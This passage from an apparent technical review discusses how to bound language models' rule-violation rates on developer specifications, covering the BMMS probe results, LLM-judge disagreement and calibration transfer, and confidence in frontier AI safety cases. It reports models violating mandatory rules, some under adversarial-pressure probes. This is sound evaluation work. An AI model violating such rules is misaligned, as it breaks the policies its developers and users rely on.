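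Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, start from any written policy. They extracted 1,003 obligations from eleven documents, including two developers' specifications, financial regulations and laws on AI transparency. Three language models voted on whether an AI system could comply with or violate each obligation in a single response, and 489 obligations passed. Rhodes and Singer withheld 88 because testing them would have meant requesting prohibited content, and 397 of the remaining 401 entered the final test.

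Each rule has four fixed prompts, or probes: a direct request, a request inside a scenario, a borderline case and a request under adversarial pressure. A judge scores each answer as compliant, marginal or a violation. The overall score is a weighted average in which a "must" rule counts more than three times as much as a "should" rule.

GPT-4o violated the mandatory rules in OpenAI's specification on 58 of 160 probes, or 36%. Claude Haiku 4.5 violated those in Anthropic's document on none of 88 probes, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 3 of 87. Adversarial pressure lowered GPT-4o's overall score by 0.213 and barely affected the two Claude models. On a smaller set of probes, the newer GPT-5.5 still violated 31.7% of mandatory rules, compared with 41.5% for GPT-4o.

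Part of the difference comes from the documents. Every model scored higher on Anthropic's document than on OpenAI's, including models from unrelated companies, and the Claude models violated about 19% of OpenAI's mandatory rules. After adjusting for difficulty, Rhodes and Singer could not establish that any model favored its own developer's document. The *SpecEval* averages for different developers may not be directly comparable either, because the developers' documents can differ in difficulty.

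| Work | Quantity | Data | Prompts | Method | Treatment of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lumos*, driving | Rate of correct answers | 200 per specification | Simulated road scenes | Clopper–Pearson | Separate |
| *Lumos*, privacy | Average probability of keeping an address private | 50 per specification | One request after random jailbreak instructions | Empirical Bernstein | Separate; δ split between the two ends |
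| Nazeri and colleagues | Probability of a harmful answer | 1,000 tokens | One fixed prompt | Guaranteed lower limit | Single quantity |
| Lamb and colleagues | A judge's error rate | 792 to 300,567 labelled answers | Same source as the labelled answers | PAC-Bayes | Single quantity |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Adherence to a document | 20 per statement | Model-written, spread over judge scores | Average | Averaged |
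| Rhodes and Singer | Weighted compliance | 4 per rule | Fixed, with increasing pressure | Average; bootstrap over rules | Averaged |

### What four clean probes can show

Suppose a model passes all four probes for a rule. If the probes were a random sample of the prompts that matter, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the violation rate would be

1 − 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 53%.

A model that violated the rule half the time would pass all four probes about 6% of the time. For a model that passes all four, the two-sided Clopper–Pearson formula that Nazeri and colleagues use gives an upper limit of 60% on the violation rate. If limits were published for all 397 rules with 95% joint confidence, this limit would rise to 89%. *SpecEval* uses 20 prompts per statement, so a statement with no violations would have a limit of 14%.

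But the probes aren't a random sample. Rhodes and Singer chose one probe of each kind to apply increasing pressure, so even the 53% doesn't follow from their data. The adversarial probe may be much harder than typical prompts, or it may miss the prompts that cause trouble in practice. A clean record shows only that the model passed those four probes. A violation is more informative because it disproves any claim that the model always follows the rule, though it doesn't show how often users would see one.

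An average over rules can have a much narrower interval. Claude Haiku's 88 clean probes cover 22 mandatory rules. If they were independent random samples, four for each rule, the average violation rate over the 22 rules would be at most

1 − 0.05^(1/88) ≈ 3.3%

with 95% confidence. A single rule could still have a violation rate of 53%, because this would add only 2.4 percentage points to the average. With 397 equally weighted rules, a model could violate one rule every time and still have an average violation rate of only 0.25%. An average therefore can't certify that every rule holds.

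Averages are more useful for comparing models on the same probes. GPT-5.5 scored 0.090 higher than GPT-4o, with a 95% bootstrap interval of 0.045 to 0.137. The bootstrap resamples rules, so this interval describes how the difference might vary with another set of similar rules, but not with other prompts for the same rules or with another judge.

The violation rate also depends on whether one counts probes or rules. GPT-4o violated mandatory rules on 36% of probes, but it violated 71% of the rules at least once. If violations on each rule's four probes were independent and equally likely for every rule, it would have violated about 83% of the rules at least once. The lower observed figure suggests that violations cluster in particular rules.

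A certificate for all 397 rules would need much more data than the existing test's 1,588 probes. To show with the all-pass rule that every violation rate is at most 1%, the certifier would need 299 random prompts per rule, all answered without a violation, or about 119,000 answers in total.

### Judges that disagree

The intervals above account for the random choice of prompts but not for wrong labels from the judge. *Lumos* treats the judge as an external tool and leaves its errors outside the certificate, and C-SafeGen relies on its guardrail in much the same way.

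To test how much scores depend on the judge, Rhodes and Singer had two other judges from different companies score stored answers. One scored them 0.037 higher on average than the original judge, and the other scored them 0.098 lower. One model's score varied by 0.216 across the three judges. The order of the models hardly changed, so the scores were more reliable for ranking than as absolute values. But a requirement compares a rate with a fixed threshold, so a certifier can't rely on the ranking alone.

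More answers would make disagreement between judges easier to overlook. On the 40 mandatory-rule probes that all three judges scored, GPT-4o's violation rate was 35.0%, 22.5% or 42.5%, depending on the judge. The 95% interval for the first rate, 14 violations in 40 probes, is about 21% to 52%, which happens to include all three rates. With 4,000 random probes and the same observed rate of 35%, the interval would be 33.5% to 36.5% and would exclude the other two judges' rates.

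Judges can also disagree about what a rule means. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) used three models to judge whether answers complied with OpenAI's specification. Each pair of judges agreed about 70% of the time. In scenarios where OpenAI's models had behaved most differently from one another, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases when failure was decided by majority vote, and in 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. A specification therefore has to state how it combines judges' verdicts as well as how it combines requirements.

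In *SpecEval*, judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's written rule asked for disclaimers and generic advice. Ahmed's team considered this a fault in the rule. Testing more prompts would produce the same low score.

Translating a document into rules adds another source of error. A human expert reviewed obligations from developers' specifications and agreed that 17 of 18 kept by the *BMMS* panel applied to an AI system, but would also have kept 10 of 18 that the panel rejected. Some extracted rules had lost their exceptions, so a model that correctly used an exception would count as violating the rule. The score and any interval around it therefore apply only to the selected and simplified rules.

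### Calibration that does not transfer

R1's correction assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on the assistant's test answers as on the labelled cases. This assumption can fail when a tester measures the judge's error rates on one model's answers and reuses them for another model.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an extreme example, comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with Mistral Large as the judge. J, which measures how well the judge separates correct answers from incorrect ones, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Gemma's true accuracy was 0.048 higher than Qwen's. With one shared correction for both models, the estimated difference was −0.330, with a 95% interval of −0.493 to −0.194. The estimate had the wrong sign, and the whole interval was well below the true difference.

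Measuring the judge separately for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from −0.635 to 0.528. A different estimator, PPI++, starts with an estimate from human labels on each model's own answers and uses the judge to refine it. Its interval, 0.059 to 0.237, had the right sign but narrowly excluded the true difference.

Checking whether J differs between models helps, but it can miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in J included zero, so the check detected no difference. Yet the shared correction gave an interval of −0.156 to −0.030 for the difference in accuracy, which excludes the true difference of 0.003.

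A certifier can account for possible transfer error by stating a range for it. Transfer error lowers θ if q0 is lower on the test answers than on the labelled cases, or if q1 is higher. If q0 may be up to d0 lower and q1 up to d1 higher, the certifier computes the usual confidence limits, then lowers the limit for q0 by d0 and raises the limit for q1 by d1. These adjustments use none of δ because d0 and d1 are assumptions about a fixed error, not statements about random samples.

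The version of R1 without division shows how much error the certificate can tolerate:

p + 0.1·q0 − 0.9·q1 − 0.1 ≥ 0.

With R1 tested at the full δ, the Clopper–Pearson limits are about 0.917 for p, 0.787 for q0 and 0.977 for q1. The left side is then at least 0.016, so R1 still passes as long as

0.1·d0 + 0.9·d1 ≤ 0.016.

| Possible transfer error | Lower limit for θ | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.921 | Passes |
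| q0 up to 0.05 lower | 0.915 | Passes |
| Both rates off by up to 0.01 | 0.908 | Passes |
| q1 up to 0.02 higher | 0.897 | Fails |
| Both rates off by up to 0.02 | 0.895 | Fails |

R1 can tolerate an error of 0.16 in q0 but only about 0.018 in q1. If the labelled violations were cruder than real ones, as in the earlier example, q0 would be too high, but R1 could tolerate a large error of this kind. R1 is at greater risk if the judge recognises compliant answers more often in the test than it did among the labelled cases.

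The certificate should state the assumed range beside δ, because the 95% confidence holds only if the range is correct. A defensible range may be hard to find, since the estimated difference in J between models was between 0.03 and 0.35 in the biology and mathematics comparisons. Labelling a random sample of the assistant's own answers removes the need to assume a range, but requires new labels for each model.

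The 0.216 spread between judges in *BMMS* is between uncorrected scores, and R1's formula already removes the part of it that q0 and q1 measure correctly. Subtracting the full spread from the limit on θ would therefore be wrong.

### Confidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, some of which may come from statistical tests and others from expert judgement. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to calculate confidence in one such argument, which claims that a model can't provide meaningful help with cyberattacks. They used a framework called Assurance 2.0 and considered two ways of combining confidence:

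- The sum of doubts adds the probabilities that each part is wrong, as the union bound does.
- The product method multiplies the probabilities that each part is right, which assumes that the parts are independent.

Multiplying the confidences and adding the doubts give almost the same answer when doubts are small. A seven-part fragment of the argument needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall. If each part had only 95% confidence, overall confidence would be 70% with the product method and 65% with the sum of doubts.

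This is consistent with the intersection-union test, which would let a certifier test each of seven requirements at the full δ. In that test, δ limits how often the procedure certifies a system that violates any of them, whereas confidence in a safety case is a degree of belief that its claims are true.

Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could reach 99.3% for claims that depend on judgements about the future, and a complete safety case has many more than seven parts. They tried to make the judgements more reproducible by having language models play a panel of experts who estimate probabilities. Reproducible estimates can still be wrong, especially if the models share misconceptions. The researchers found credible numbers hard to obtain but thought that trying could improve the argument by exposing its weak points.

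Their result applies to an argument in which every part has to hold. Several separate arguments for the same claim could give more confidence, because only one of them has to be sound. If two independent arguments each leave 10% doubt, the combined doubt is 1%. If the arguments are not independent, for example because both rely on the same judge, the combined doubt can be as high as 10%.

The evidence may also support a weaker claim than the one the argument needs. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a worked safety case that includes an argument from Google DeepMind about what a model cannot do. An earlier analysis found that tests on proxy tasks only weakly supported the stronger claims, such as that the model lacks the stealth of the best humans in real deployment. The safety case as a whole was too immature for the analysts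 to calculate confidence or remaining doubt. A small δ for the proxy tests would not show that their results carry over to real deployment, because it limits only the sampling error on those tasks.

Alternatively, a developer can put the probability inside the claim, arguing that a system's harmful-output rate is at most 2% on a stated distribution of prompts rather than that the system poses no unacceptable risk. A statistical certificate can support the 2% claim directly. The developer then has to show that the distribution, the labels and the limit are appropriate.

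### Guidance on reporting uncertainty

In February 2026, NIST distinguished benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, and this distinction applies to tests of developer specifications. The average over the fixed probes in *BMMS* measures performance on those probes. Applying it to future users requires a further argument that the probes represent their prompts.

Other industries have standards for how much safety work a given level of risk requires, such as ISO 26262 for electronic systems in cars and DO-178C for aircraft software. In February 2025, Barrett and colleagues wrote that no equivalent existed for frontier AI, and that they knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence in safety cases for frontier AI. They recommended creating such guidelines and having critics from outside the developer look for flaws in each safety case.

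*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* provides a checklist for evaluations that use a language-model judge. Under this checklist, evaluators should report whether they corrected the judge's scores, which model's answers they used to measure the judge, and how many labels they had. They should also give q0, q1 and J with intervals and explain which sources of randomness each interval covers. When J is low or differs between models, they should make a weaker claim rather than choose the estimator that gives the most favorable result.
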